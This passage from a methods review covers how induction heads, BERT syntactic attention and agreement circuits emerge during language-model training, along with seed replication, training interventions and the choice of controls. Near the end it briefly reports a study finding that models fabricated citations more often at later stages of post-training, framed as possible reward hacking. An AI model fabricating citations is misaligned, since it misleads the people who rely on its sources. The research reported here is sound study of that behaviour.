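Xu removed the heads that had dropped out to see whether they still mattered. In Pythia 1B, removing three of them reduced accuracy on an induction task by 10.2 percentage points when induction first formed, but did no harm at the end of training. Those heads had become attention sinks. In OLMoE, one head's attention to the induction target fell from 156 times the level for other positions to that level or below. Removing it still reduced accuracy by 3.1 points at the end of training, a large loss because the intact models scored only about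 4 to 5% by then.

This OLMoE head had started to attend to the previous occurrence of the current token. That could be the first step of the alternative form of induction that Olsson and colleagues saw signs of in GPT-2. If so, the head had changed its role within the mechanism, and a test for the usual attention pattern missed the change. Xu had only one run of each model and saw this kind of change in only one model, so it is unclear how common it is.

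Low overlap is also weak evidence that the computation changed. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) searched five fully trained Pythia models for the circuit that copies a repeated sequence, using common tokens in some searches and rare ones in others. The 75 resulting circuits had clearly different connections, and even repeated searches with the same kind of token gave different circuits. But connections found only with one group of tokens also helped with the others, and in models above 70 million parameters, a shared core recovered at least 99% of circuit performance.

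A method that never detected a difference would give the same result, so the researchers ran a positive control. They trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from memory after another, and confirmed by ablation that the two rules used different components. The same procedure then found differences in structure and function. The equivalent test for checkpoints would check whether a circuit found at onset still performs the task later, and whether the final circuit already performed it at onset.

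### Why seeds are the unit of replication

Adding test items makes the estimated onset for one run more precise but gives no information about other runs. Suppose onsets vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 500 steps, and a 100-item test dates each run's onset with an independent error of 50 steps. An estimate of the average onset from one run then has a standard error of about 502 steps. Using 10,000 items reduces this only to about 500, while using ten runs with the original 100 items reduces it to about 159.

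The number of seeds also limits claims about order. If two unrelated events are equally likely to come in either order, the predicted order will appear in every run by chance 12.5% of the time with three runs, about 3% with five, and about 0.1% with ten.

The largest public resource for such tests comes from van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*. They trained nine new runs at each of five Pythia sizes, making ten per size with the originals. The seed changed both the starting weights and the composition of the batches. To date phases of training, they computed summary statistics of the weights at each checkpoint and fitted a statistical model that assigned every checkpoint to one of five states. The table gives the average step of the first and last changes of state, with the spread across seeds:

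| Parameters | First change | Last change |
|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 5,000 ± 700 | 108,000 ± 2,700 |
| 31 million | 7,000 ± 700 | 104,000 ± 2,000 |
| 70 million | 6,000 ± 600 | 94,000 ± 2,500 |
| 160 million | 2,000 ± 0 | 100,000 ± 1,600 |
| 410 million | 18,000 ± 22,600 | 114,000 ± 4,900 |

The dates agree well across runs in the four smaller sizes. At 160 million parameters the spread is zero because all ten runs changed state at the same checkpoint, but checkpoints there are 1,000 steps apart, so smaller differences would not show. At 410 million parameters the timing of the first change varied greatly, even though the table leaves out two runs with sudden spikes in their loss, so a single run of that size would be a poor guide to the timing.

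A phase of this kind is not the same as the formation of a named mechanism. Van der Wal and colleagues note that early changes may happen too consistently across seeds to reveal a link with circuits. If every run enters a phase at the same checkpoint, we can't check whether runs that enter it late also form induction heads late. Howe's 30 seeds made that comparison possible.

An onset that repeats across seeds could also come from word statistics. On multiple-choice questions, the PolyPythias runs agreed most around step 1,000, at about 0.7 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and then settled near 0.5. The researchers suspect that the early peak came from models choosing the same wrong answers. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) reports a similar pattern in next-token predictions, which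 became sharply more alike across seeds, then sharply less alike, and later grew closer again only in larger models.

### Abilities that vary more than phases

Particular abilities can vary much more between the same runs. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) used all ten seeds at each of the five Pythia sizes. On a simple task of continuing a repeated string, every run with 160 million or 410 million parameters succeeded by the end of training, but some smaller runs never did. The onset also differed widely between seeds of the same size. Their main analysis used one prompt per task, so some of the variation may come from the prompt, though they report that tests with several prompts support the findings.

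When some runs succeed and others fail, the average may describe none of them. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that performance across seeds can fall into two separate groups, even under continuous measures of loss. If five runs have an onset at step 2,000 and five at step 20,000, the average onset is step 11,000, although no run had its onset near that step. Researchers should therefore plot each seed separately and report how many runs never reached the threshold.

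Induction timing was more stable across the seeds that Aoyama and colleagues tried, but different heads could still be responsible in different seeds. In *What a Small Autoregressive Transformer Briefly Learns and Then Forgets*, Li and Sreedhar trained a model with 11.5 million parameters on simple stories, using five seeds. Most tests of word associations met the paper's standard for a reproducible emergence time. On three of the eight tests of sentence structure, scores rose and then collapsed in every seed, including a fall from 74% to 24% on a test of ending sentences.

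They then looked for the cause of that collapse in two further seeds. The critical head was in the first layer both times, but it was the first head in one seed and the second in the other. The numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, since swapping two heads, with all their weights, leaves the network's output unchanged. Head numbers are therefore useful only for following a head through one run, and researchers comparing seeds need to look at what heads do and which layers they are in.

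### Controls for a rival mechanism

Researchers can start by listing the rules that could produce the behaviour and counting how often each gives the right answer on their test, as Liao and Liang did. If two rules are always right, researchers need new items on which the rules disagree. For induction, a text might contain A B twice and then A C once before A appears again. A model that copies the latest continuation predicts C, while one that adds up all the earlier matches may predict B. These items work like the conflict items for token statistics, except that both rules here use the context. Researchers should run them on several seeds and at several checkpoints after the onset, since the rule a model uses can change while its accuracy stays the same.

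To check which components carry the behaviour, the researcher can remove the heads identified at onset when testing later checkpoints, and the heads identified in the final checkpoint when testing checkpoints around the onset. Both results need a comparison with the effect of removing random heads from the same layers.

In a related test in the other direction, Baherwani and colleagues recorded each head's attention pattern at the first checkpoint with an ability and imposed it on the same head at the checkpoint before. Imposing the patterns of up to 16 heads together recovered most of the later performance. This is good evidence that attention was the missing part and the rest of the earlier network was nearly ready. However, they chose the heads by their effect on the same prompt, which probably exaggerates the recovery.

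The researchers also left out heads whose attention to the first token had increased at every position. Many of the heads with the largest effects were among these, especially at early checkpoints, and the researchers wanted to focus on patterns they could interpret. But the excluded heads were turning into attention sinks, so sink formation may have contributed to the jump in performance alongside the copying heads. Imposing only the sink patterns on the earlier checkpoint would show how much of the jump they can produce without the copying heads.

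## Changing training to test whether the mechanism matters

Imposing an attention pattern on an earlier checkpoint shows what that checkpoint lacked, but not whether the network could have learned the ability another way. To find out whether a mechanism helps a network learn, researchers have to change the training run and see whether the ability appears at a different time.

### What ablating a finished model leaves open

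Ablation can give good evidence about what a finished model uses. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), models had to predict artificial token sequences. Zeroing all their induction heads reduced models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance performance and made a 3-billion-parameter model much worse. Zeroing an equal number of other heads did little harm. These models clearly relied on induction heads for the task, but they might still have learned it another way if the heads had been blocked from the start of training.

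A network can also come to depend on a component it never needed. Suppose a head forms early and later layers learn to cancel part of its output. Removing the head then causes errors because those layers still subtract the missing output, even if a network trained without the head would have done equally well. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) compares such leftovers to the human tailbone. Ranadive and colleagues found the reverse in the class-selective neurons they studied, which mattered in the first few epochs but hardly at all in the finished network.

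Disabling components in a finished model can give a different result from disabling them during training. In *Learning from Negative Examples* (2025), a model learned an unwanted behaviour from training examples that warned against it. Setting four suspected features to zero in the finished model left the rate of the behaviour at 88%, but fine-tuning the model with the suspected features held at zero reduced it to 0%. Fine-tuning could have lowered the rate by itself, so the second result needs to be compared with the same fine-tuning without the features held at zero.

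Repeating an ablation at every checkpoint shows when a network starts to depend on a component, but all the checkpoints come from one training run in which nothing prevented the component from forming. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, therefore classify such measurements as correlational evidence about learning.

### Interventions on training

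Researchers can test whether a mechanism matters by changing training so that it forms earlier, later or not at all, then comparing when the behaviour appears with when it appears in an otherwise identical run. They can add a term to the loss that penalises or rewards the mechanism, change the data that the mechanism learns from, or hold part of the network fixed. Examples of such interventions include the smeared key that Olsson and colleagues built into small models, the graded edits to the pronoun evidence in TinyStories, the changes to the readout's learning rate, and Howe's runs in which induction couldn't form.

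Delaying the mechanism should delay the behaviour if the behaviour depends on the mechanism, but not if the mechanism is only a by-product of training.

### Syntactic attention in BERT

Chen and colleagues' study of BERT set the pattern for this kind of test in language models. BERT learns by filling in hidden words from the text on both sides. Some of its attention heads come to link grammatically related words, such as an adjective and its noun. Chen and colleagues measured this syntactic attention by taking the best head for each type of grammatical relation and counting how often its strongest link was to the correct word.

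They trained BERT with three seeds, and in every run the loss dropped steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. Two onsets fell within this drop. Syntactic attention spiked at the first, which they call the structure onset. Accuracy on BLiMP, the benchmark of grammatical sentence pairs, turned upwards at the second, the capabilities onset. They dated both by greatest acceleration, choosing the step t that maximises

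[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

where f is the measured score and Δ is a fixed number of steps. The jumps remained under continuous measures, and also when they plotted the scores against the distance the weights had moved instead of against steps. Warm-up had ended at step 10,000, so it doesn't explain them.

The order of the two onsets suggests that syntactic attention leads to grammatical ability. But across 25 published BERT runs with different seeds, those with more syntactic attention had neither lower loss nor higher BLiMP accuracy, which gives some reason to doubt this. All 25 were ordinary runs, so the comparison doesn't test what happens when syntactic attention fails to form.

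Chen and colleagues therefore added a term, called a regulariser, to the loss:

L(x) = L_MLM(x) + λ Σ γ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

L_MLM is the ordinary loss on the hidden words, and the sum covers every pair of grammatically linked words that an automatic parser finds in the text. For each pair, γ is the largest attention weight that any head gives from the first word to the second, plus the largest from the second to the first. If these weights are 0.6 and 0.3, γ is 0.9. A positive λ makes training suppress syntactic attention, and a negative λ promotes it. With λ at 0.001, a text with 400 pairs that each have a γ of 0.9 adds 0.36 to the loss, which is large enough to affect what the model learns.

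The averages over three seeds after 100,000 steps are below. The researchers fine-tuned each model on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks.

| Syntactic attention | Loss | GLUE | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

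When syntactic attention was suppressed throughout training, neither onset clearly appeared. Chen and colleagues conclude that syntactic attention is necessary for handling complex grammar. That conclusion is somewhat too strong, because the suppressed models still scored 0.67 on BLiMP, where guessing scores 0.50.

Suppression also raised the loss and lowered GLUE, so the models may have done worse on grammar because they were worse at everything. But the promoted models had an even higher loss and a lower GLUE score, and their BLiMP accuracy was normal, so a model that is worse overall doesn't necessarily do worse on BLiMP. By 300,000 steps the suppressed models had nearly caught up on GLUE (0.73 against 0.74) but were further behind on BLiMP (0.62 against 0.75). This fits a specific effect on grammar, although the standard error of each BLiMP figure was 0.05.

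### The early alternative strategy

The suppressed models' loss curve turned downwards at about 6,000 steps, well before the steep drop in the ordinary runs, but declined much more gradually. For a while these models did better than both the ordinary and the promoted ones. Chen and colleagues call the early turn the alternative strategy onset and think the models had learned to draw on wider context. The models' predictions improved first where they could see a long stretch of surrounding text, and their heads gave less weight to the nearest words. The penalty had removed one way of predicting words, which made it easier for a competing one to develop.

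The researchers also varied how long the suppression lasted. When the penalty ended at step 3,000, syntactic attention arrived sooner and spiked higher than usual. The loss at 100,000 steps was slightly lower, but this advantage had gone by 300,000 steps. Much longer suppression delayed and weakened the spike, and when suppression lasted long enough, the spike no longer appeared. Whenever the structure onset moved, the capabilities onset still came after it. This is stronger evidence of a connection than the order in ordinary runs, because two unconnected events would not be expected to keep their order when the researchers moved one of them.

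The penalty may have affected more than syntactic attention. Grammatically linked words are usually close together, so penalising attention between them also discourages attention to nearby words. Chen and colleagues accept that the real cause could be a structure closely associated with syntactic attention. Applying an equal penalty to attention between grammatically unrelated words at the same distances would help to separate the effect of suppressing syntactic attention from that of suppressing attention to nearby words.

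### Removing the reward for copying

Later researchers have applied the approach to induction heads in models closer to those in use. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, trained models with a billion parameters and left out of the loss every token that an induction head could have predicted. If a text contains A B and later A B again, the second B doesn't count toward the loss. This rule excluded 31.7% of the training tokens.

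Excluding so much text might itself weaken copying, so they trained another model with the same number of tokens excluded at random. At step 5,000, accuracy on repeated random tokens was 93.7% in the ordinary model, 93.5% with random exclusions and 13.3% with targeted exclusions, so the drop was due to which tokens were excluded.

Şahin and colleagues then tested in-context learning that copying can't produce, such as continuing "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt" with "Cairo". Over 34 tasks of this kind, the model trained against copying averaged 19.5% and the ordinary model 20.6%. Some prompts happened to include the right answer among their examples. With those examples removed, the models scored 22.1% and 15.1% respectively, and began to improve at about the same time. If induction heads were a necessary step toward this ability, weakening them should have delayed it.

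The intervention weakened copying without eliminating it. By the end of training, accuracy on repeated random tokens was 66% below the ordinary model's, and some weak induction heads had formed. A stricter version also excluded tokens that closely resemble a repeat, such as a word with and without a leading space. It reduced copying by 89% but left out more than half of the training tokens. When the examples didn't contain the answer, the model still beat the ordinary one on 16 of the 26 tasks that showed a clear difference.

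The targeted exclusions withheld practice at copying and also discouraged it, because copying the token that followed an earlier occurrence gave the wrong answer at every position that still counted toward the loss. A model that has learned not to copy has an advantage on prompts that never contain the answer, which may explain some of this model's lead on them. The similar onsets are easier to interpret, but the main results come from one seed per condition.

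Şahin and colleagues also recomputed Olsson and colleagues' score for in-context learning, the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. The score jumped as usual in the ordinary model, but the jump disappeared when they used only positions where copying couldn't help. The sudden rise in that score therefore reflects copying much more than in-context learning in general.

### Changing the data that induction heads learn from

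*Mechanistic Data Attribution* describes a way to find the training samples that do most to form a particular head. It estimates a sample's influence as

influence = −∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L

where f measures how strongly the head promotes the right token on repeated random text, L is the loss on the sample, and H describes how the loss curves as the weights change. All three terms use only the head's own weights. The influence is positive if training on the sample would shift those weights in a direction that improves the head's copying.

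These scores are only estimates, so the researchers tested them by retraining four Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. For the smallest model, they scored about a million samples from steps 1,000 to 1,999, then either duplicated the top 100,000 or stopped the model from learning from them. Duplicating these samples made the induction head form sooner, and excluding them delayed or weakened it. Duplicating or excluding random samples had little effect. Many of the most influential samples were highly repetitive, including XML, LaTeX and meaningless strings of letters. But repetition explained only part of the effect, because other samples with the same repeated two- and three-token phrases, matched on source and variety, had a smaller effect.

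The influential samples didn't have to come from the period when the head formed. The researchers took samples from early, middle and late parts of the window and used each set to replace influential samples in steps 1,400 to 1,500. Every set worked better than random replacements. In another run, they masked a random 95% of the samples in the window, and the head's score still rose. Both results are evidence against the idea that the arrival of some special batch of data determines when the head forms.

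The masking result is less surprising than it sounds, because the model still learned from about 51 of the usual 1,024 samples at each step. Cutting the batch size to a twentieth shouldn't prevent the head from forming, but it should roughly triple the number of steps to onset, according to the formula that Aoyama and colleagues fitted to induction onsets.

In these experiments the in-context learning score rose and fell with the induction heads, and the researchers present this as direct causal evidence that the heads support in-context learning. They used nearly the same loss-based score as Olsson and colleagues, so the result mainly supports a link with copying. They also acknowledge that other factors may be involved. Repetitive text could teach a model to exploit repetition in ways other than forming induction heads.

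Promoting a mechanism doesn't necessarily make a model depend on it. In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) trained models with up to a billion parameters on natural text mixed with snippets of 20 random tokens repeated once. Control models received snippets with the second half in reverse order. All models of a given size trained for the same number of steps. The snippets increased induction activity, but the largest models averaged 24.2 on standard few-shot tests when trained on natural text alone and 24.3 with the best mixture. Removing the strongest induction heads did the most relative harm to the models trained only on natural text. Sabry and Belz conclude that the extra induction heads were largely redundant. They compared only finished models, so their results don't show whether the snippets changed when any ability appeared.

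### Holding parts of the circuit fixed

Singh and colleagues intervened directly on the network's activity. They trained small two-layer transformers on sequences of two labelled images followed by an unlabelled image of the same kind as one of them. The labels were random in each sequence, so the models had to find the matching image and copy its label. The loss plateaued while the models guessed between the two labels, then fell suddenly as induction heads formed.

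Ablating single heads in the finished network was misleading because the remaining heads could make up for the loss. Removing the strongest of the eight second-layer heads lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point, even though that head alone could solve 98% of the sequences. Removing any other head made almost no difference. Singh and colleagues then trained the network again with only one second-layer head working, once for each head. Every version learned the task, but later than the full network, so the extra heads made learning faster but weren't necessary for it.

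To find out why the loss fell so suddenly, they clamped parts of the circuit, which means that they made those parts behave perfectly from the first step and let the rest learn:

| Part clamped | What the loss did |
|---|---|
| None | Plateau, then a fall lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| Attention to the previous token | Nearly the same |
| Whole first layer | Much sharper fall, about 75,000 iterations |
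| Copying the label | Short plateau, then a fall of about 50,000 iterations |
| Matching the image | Smooth fall from the start |
| First layer and copying | Nearly smooth fall |

They concluded that the sudden fall comes from the interaction of three parts that would each develop smoothly alone: the first layer, the matching step and the copying step. In a simple model of this, the output is a × b × c and the target is 1. The gradient that pushes a upwards is (1 − abc) × bc. If all three numbers start at 0.1, this gradient is about 0.01, so a hardly moves. If a is 0.1 but b and c are already 1, the gradient is 0.9. When all three start small, they grow slowly until they are large enough to speed one another up, and then the output rises quickly.

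Copying seemed to appear suddenly even when Singh and colleagues inserted a perfect matching step into saved checkpoints of an ordinary run. Copying had developed slowly in that run because the matching step wasn't working yet. Only the run with matching clamped throughout training showed that copying can develop smoothly.

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, tested whether an induction head needs anything outside its own circuit to form. They simplified a two-layer transformer until they could prove that training changes only 19 quantities, however large the model. Three of these make up the induction head. One makes each label attend to the item before it, one lets the final item find the label stored with its match, and one turns that label into the answer. When they allowed only these three to change, the induction head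 still formed, slightly sooner than when all 19 could change.

The proof assumes weights that start at zero, training on the whole data distribution at every step, and data with no preferred direction. Natural text has more structure, which may affect the order of events. Muşat and colleagues proved that in the three-quantity version, the answer step always forms first and attention to the preceding item last. In Pythia, the previous-token head came first, possibly because attending to the previous token helps to predict ordinary text even without induction, as it did in Howe's blocked runs. The experiment therefore shows that an induction head can form without help from other learned structure, but not that it does so in a language model.

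### Checking for side effects

Almost any change to training can make a model worse in general, and a worse model will probably acquire most abilities later. The most useful control is an equally strong intervention on something irrelevant, like the random exclusions and random deletions in the experiments on induction heads. Ablation studies of finished models use the same kind of control. For example, *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) also removes a direction that had failed an earlier test.

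Equal strength is hard to define. Şahin and colleagues excluded the same number of tokens in both conditions, but at step 5,000 the validation loss was 2.67 in the ordinary model, 2.70 with random exclusions and 3.76 with targeted ones. The targeted exclusions mostly harmed prediction of repeated text, so the 3.76 alone would overstate how widespread the damage was. At the tested positions where copying can't help, the loss was lower than in the ordinary model.

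That is an example of checking abilities the intervention shouldn't affect. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* did the same for duplicated samples and found that loss on general text and knowledge of facts stayed close to normal in three Pythia models. Such checks work best with abilities that are still developing, since an ability the model already has may survive damage that would delay a new one.

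Clamping also has side effects. When Singh and colleagues forced one first-layer head to attend to the previous token, learning hardly changed. Forcing all the first-layer heads to do so slowed it severely, probably because some of them normally help with copying. When they reused a trained first layer from another seed, the second layer learned much more slowly than with a first layer from its own seed, because the information was in a different part of the residual stream. A researcher who saw only that run could wrongly attribute the delay to what the first layer computes rather than to where it writes the result.

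Testing an intervention at several doses also helps, because a larger dose should usually have a larger effect, as it did when researchers changed "an" to "a" at increasing rates. But the relation can be irregular. In the BERT experiments, ending the suppression near step 6,000, while the alternative strategy was forming, produced worse models than ending it well before or well after. If Chen and colleagues had tested only that stopping point, they would have overestimated the harm of a short suppression.

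### What a moved onset shows

If suppressing a mechanism delays a behaviour and a matched control doesn't, something the intervention changed affects when the behaviour appears. To attribute the delay to the mechanism, researchers also need to show that the mechanism formed later, and by a plausible amount. A delay doesn't prove that the mechanism is indispensable. The Pythia models with influential samples removed eventually reached about the same induction scores as the others.

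Blocking a mechanism can have little visible effect if the network can learn the same ability another way. Suppose a network would learn to copy by one route at step 2,000 and by another at step 2,200. Blocking the first route would delay copying by only 200 steps, and with checkpoints every 500 steps the delay might not show up at all, even though the first route produces the ability in every ordinary run. Blocking both routes would reveal the redundancy, if the researcher knows about the second.

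Compensation between heads causes a related problem. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) notes that later components can make up for an ablated one even in a finished model, and a network still in training can also change its weights. In the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, interventions on the data lowered one head's induction score by 0.26 while other heads grew stronger. A researcher who followed only that head would greatly overestimate how much induction had weakened. Researchers should therefore measure the mechanism across all heads before interpreting an onset whose timing did not change.

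Promotion can reveal effects that redundancy hides. In the example with two routes, bringing the first forward to step 1,000 makes copying appear then, whatever happens to the second. But promoting one part of a mechanism does little if another part is delaying the mechanism. The circuit in Singh and colleagues' networks needs attention to the previous token, but clamping that attention barely changed the onset because the other parts still had to develop.

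## Choosing controls for a particular claim

Researchers can't run every control for every claim, and many controls wouldn't help test a given one. They can narrow the list by asking which rival explanations could produce their measurements, and which comparisons would distinguish those rivals from the claim. The invented example here is the claim that an attention head that tracks the subject's number (singular or plural) forms between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of a small language model's training and causes correct verb agreement. The model has 12 layers of 12 heads, and its developers trained ten seeds and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps.

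### Writing out the claim

The researcher starts by writing the claim as four statements, each of which could turn out false. The first is that one head carries the subject's number to the position where the model predicts the verb. The second is that the head doesn't do this at step 1,000 but does by step 2,000. The third is that the score used to identify the head responds to the subject and not to other nouns. The fourth is that correct agreement depends on the head, meaning both that the network uses the head and that it learned agreement because the head formed.

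*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) tracks subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1B and ten seeds of Pythia-410M, using sentences such as "The keys to the cabinet". Each sentence had a singular and a plural version, and a model got the pair right only if it chose the correct verb for both. Up to step 512, every model got fewer than 2% of the pairs right, because the models preferred singular verbs whatever the subject. By step 2,000, the median accuracy of the ten seeds was 96.9%.

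The example's invented dates are therefore realistic, but its single head, used for simplicity, may not be. In Pythia-1B, two heads in the last layer accounted for nearly all of the effect early on, but by step 18,000 a head two layers below had become the most important. In every model, the top three heads at step 2,000 differed from those at the end of training. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) searched ten finished runs of Pythia-160M and found that the smallest sets sufficient for agreement had two to four heads. A researcher who knew this would write "a set of at most four heads" and name the checkpoint.

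The claim also has to specify which sentences and interventions it covers because, as *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) points out, the result of an intervention study is an average over a chosen population of both.

### Finding controls that separate the rivals

The next step is to list what else could produce each planned measurement. Word counts or general improvement could raise accuracy. A search through 144 heads could find one that scores well by luck, or one that follows the nearest noun. Removing any useful head could damage agreement along with everything else. A readout that was still developing could make the estimated date of emergence too late.

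The researcher then writes down what the claim and each rival explanation predict for each possible control, and discards the controls for which the predictions are the same. These include comparisons with untrained networks and the correlation between the head's score and accuracy across checkpoints, because word counts or general improvement could produce the same results.

Badly chosen test items can make a good control useless. In "The keys to the cabinet", the four tokens before the verb include "keys", so a 5-gram model could get the verb right from counts. In "The keys to the old cabinet", the subject is outside the model's four-token context. But in both examples the subject is also the first noun, so a head that tracks the first noun would pass. "Near the old cabinets, the key to the doors" avoids this second problem, because the first and last nouns are plural and the subject is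 singular.

It is usually best to run the separating control that takes the least computing time first. Suppose scoring new sentences takes one hour and retraining takes 500, and each has a 30% chance of ending the study. Scoring first takes 351 hours on average, and retraining first takes about 501. If the chances of failure differ a lot, it is best to order the controls by computing time divided by the chance of failure, lowest first, so a long control that the claim will probably fail may need to come early.

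### Setting the pass marks

A pass mark should be based on the smallest effect that would matter to the claim, not on statistical significance alone. The US FDA's guidance *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) describes a similar practice in some vaccine trials, where the null hypothesis is the smallest worthwhile effect instead of no effect.

Yao and colleagues provide suitable measures. Their agreement gap, G, is the average log-probability of the right verb minus that of the wrong one. They call a head necessary to the extent that replacing its output with an average closes this gap:

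necessity = (G − G after ablation) / G

They call it sufficient to the extent that inserting its output from the sentence with the other subject number has the same effect as changing the subject itself:

sufficiency = (G − G after the swap) / (G − G with the other subject)

In the final Pythia-1B, the gap G was 3.48 nats. Ablating the main head reduced it to 1.15, so the head's necessity was 67%. Swapping the head's output moved G to −1.25, while changing the subject moved it to −3.48, so the head's sufficiency was 68%.

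Even without this head, the model still favoured the right verb on average. A claim that agreement fails without the head needs a threshold near 100%, while a claim that the head accounts for most of the model's preference for the right verb can use 50%. The invented study uses 50%, so "causes" in its claim has the weaker meaning.

Measurement error means the observed effect has to exceed the mark by some margin. If the mark is 50% and the standard error is 5 percentage points, the observed effect has to be at least about 58% for the researcher to say with 95% confidence that the true effect is above the mark. To have a 90% chance of getting such a result, the true effect has to be at least about 65%.

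He, Wu and colleagues show how costly it is to test a claim close to its threshold. For a head that succeeds on a share p of prompts, and a claim that this share exceeds τ, the information from each prompt is

D = p ln(p/τ) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − τ))

A test that is sure to confirm a true claim eventually, and confirms false claims at most 5% of the time, needs at least ln(20)/D prompts on average, where D is the KL divergence of the head's true success rate from the threshold τ. If τ is 90%, that is about 290 prompts when the true rate is 94%, but about 5,200 when it is 91%. Researchers usually test a batch of prompts and accept the claim if the estimated success rate is above τ. In six GPT-2 models, doing this with 100 prompts led to accepting false claims 38% of the time when the true rate was half a percentage point below τ.

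The table sets out the invented study, with the retraining experiment last because it costs the most.

| Rival | Its prediction | Control | Pass mark | What failure would mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | Right verbs only where nearby words favour them | Conflict and agree items, with an n-gram baseline | Model at least 80% on both kinds at step 2,000; n-gram model at most 60% on conflict items | The test doesn't show that the model has learned agreement |
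| The head follows the first or nearest noun | Changing that noun changes the head's output | Swap the head's output between sentences that differ in one noun | At least 50% of the natural effect for the subject, at most 10% for other nouns | The head carries number, but not specifically the subject's |
| Lucky choice of head | On new sentences, it matters no more than other heads | Ablate it and 40 random heads from nearby layers | Necessity at least 50%, and 30 points above every random head | The head isn't special, or other heads share its work |
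| General usefulness | Removing it harms all abilities about equally | The same ablation on pronoun gender and "a"/"an" | Those gaps shrink by at most 10% | The head supports the model broadly |
| A late readout | The head already works at step 1,000 | Measure the head at every checkpoint, and swap readouts | Sufficiency under 10% at step 1,000 and over 50% at 2,000; later readouts add under 5 points of accuracy at step 1,000 | The date is wrong, though the head may be real |
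| By-product of training | Agreement arrives on time without the head | Suppress the head in training, with equal suppression of something irrelevant | At least 300 steps more delay than the irrelevant suppression, in 9 of 10 seeds | The network may use the head but didn't need it to learn agreement |

The 300-step threshold is a matter of judgement. A shorter delay would be hard to detect with checkpoints 100 steps apart, and would be small compared with a window of 1,000 steps.

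### Passing all, any or the average

Adding controls doesn't increase the false-positive rate, because the full claim has to pass all six. Suppose the claim is false because the model relies on word counts. It will then be accepted only if it passes the word-count control by mistake, which happens at most 5% of the time if that control has a 5% error rate. Requiring it to pass the other five controls as well can't raise this probability.

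Extra controls reduce power, the chance that a true claim passes. If a true claim has a 90% chance of passing each of six independent controls, it has only a 0.9⁶ = 53% chance of passing all six. In an example from the FDA, two outcomes with 80% power each give 64% power to show both. Raising the chance of passing all six controls to 90% requires about a 98.3% chance on each, which takes roughly 65% more data per control if the estimates are normally distributed. Dropping two redundant controls would raise the chance of passing them all from 53% to 66% without new data.

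The calculation usually underestimates the chance of passing every control, because controls in the same study share seeds and sentences. A run with a strong head will tend to pass several of them together. *Power analysis for cluster randomized trials with continuous coprimary endpoints* proves, for one type of clinical trial, that a stronger correlation between outcomes raises the chance of succeeding on all of them.

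If passing any one control is enough to support the claim, the false-positive rate instead grows with the number of controls. With six independent controls at the 5% level, a false claim has a 26% chance of passing at least one. Testing each at 0.83% brings the total back to 5%. Researchers who try six controls and report only the one that worked are using this rule, though few would adopt it openly for a claim like this.

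In *Efficacy assessment in trials of complex and rare diseases*, Dickson, Durrant and colleagues (2026) recommend a third rule for some drug trials, which is to combine the outcomes into one average score. They argue that requiring every outcome to succeed is unfairly strict. If a drug has no effect on either of two outcomes, the chance that both succeed by luck is far below the usual limit, so they calculate that each test could be much more lenient. The FDA rejects relaxing the tests because it wants evidence on each aspect of the disease that it considers essential.

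The FDA's reasoning fits emergence claims better, because one surviving rival explanation is enough to make the claim false. Suppose five independent controls each give a result three standard errors above the pass mark, and a sixth, the word-count control, gives a result exactly at it. Their combined score is 6.1 standard errors above the mark, with a p-value below one in a billion, even though the word-count explanation has not been ruled out. Averaging suits several measurements of the same thing, such as three ways of scoring agreement.

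A narrower claim can still hold when a control fails. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) made its headline claim conditional on two tests, and they didn't both succeed. The study did find that models fabricated citations more often at later stages of post-training, with the odds rising by a factor of about 2.4 per stage. But the headline claim required this rise to differ between the study's conditions, and it didn't. In the invented study, a failure on the late-readout control would similarly mean dropping the date but keeping the claim that the head causes agreement.

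### What agreeing seeds can establish

A sign test counts the seeds in which a difference goes the predicted way and compares that count with what fair coin tosses would produce. For the last row of the table, a seed counts as going the predicted way if suppressing the head delays agreement by at least 300 steps more than the irrelevant suppression does.

| Seeds, all agreeing | Probability if each is a coin toss | Share of all possible runs that would agree, with 95% confidence | Agreeing seeds needed for p < 0.05 |
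|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.5% | At least 37% | Impossible |
| 5 | 3.1% | At least 55% | 5 |
| 10 | 0.1% | At least 74% | 9 |

If a pattern appears in three out of three seeds, it may still hold in only a minority of runs. Five seeds can show that it holds in most runs, but only if it appears in all five. If the pattern holds in 90% of runs, it will appear in all five seeds only 59% of the time, but in at least nine of ten seeds 74% of the time. Even if it appears in all ten, that doesn't justify claiming that it holds in every run.

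The sign test assumes that, under the rival explanation, each seed is equally likely to show either result. If removing almost any head harms agreement in 95% of runs, there is about a 60% chance that all ten seeds will show harm, whichever head the researcher removes. The sign test is therefore informative only when it counts how often removing the suspected head does more harm than removing its control.

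### How the list changes with the claim

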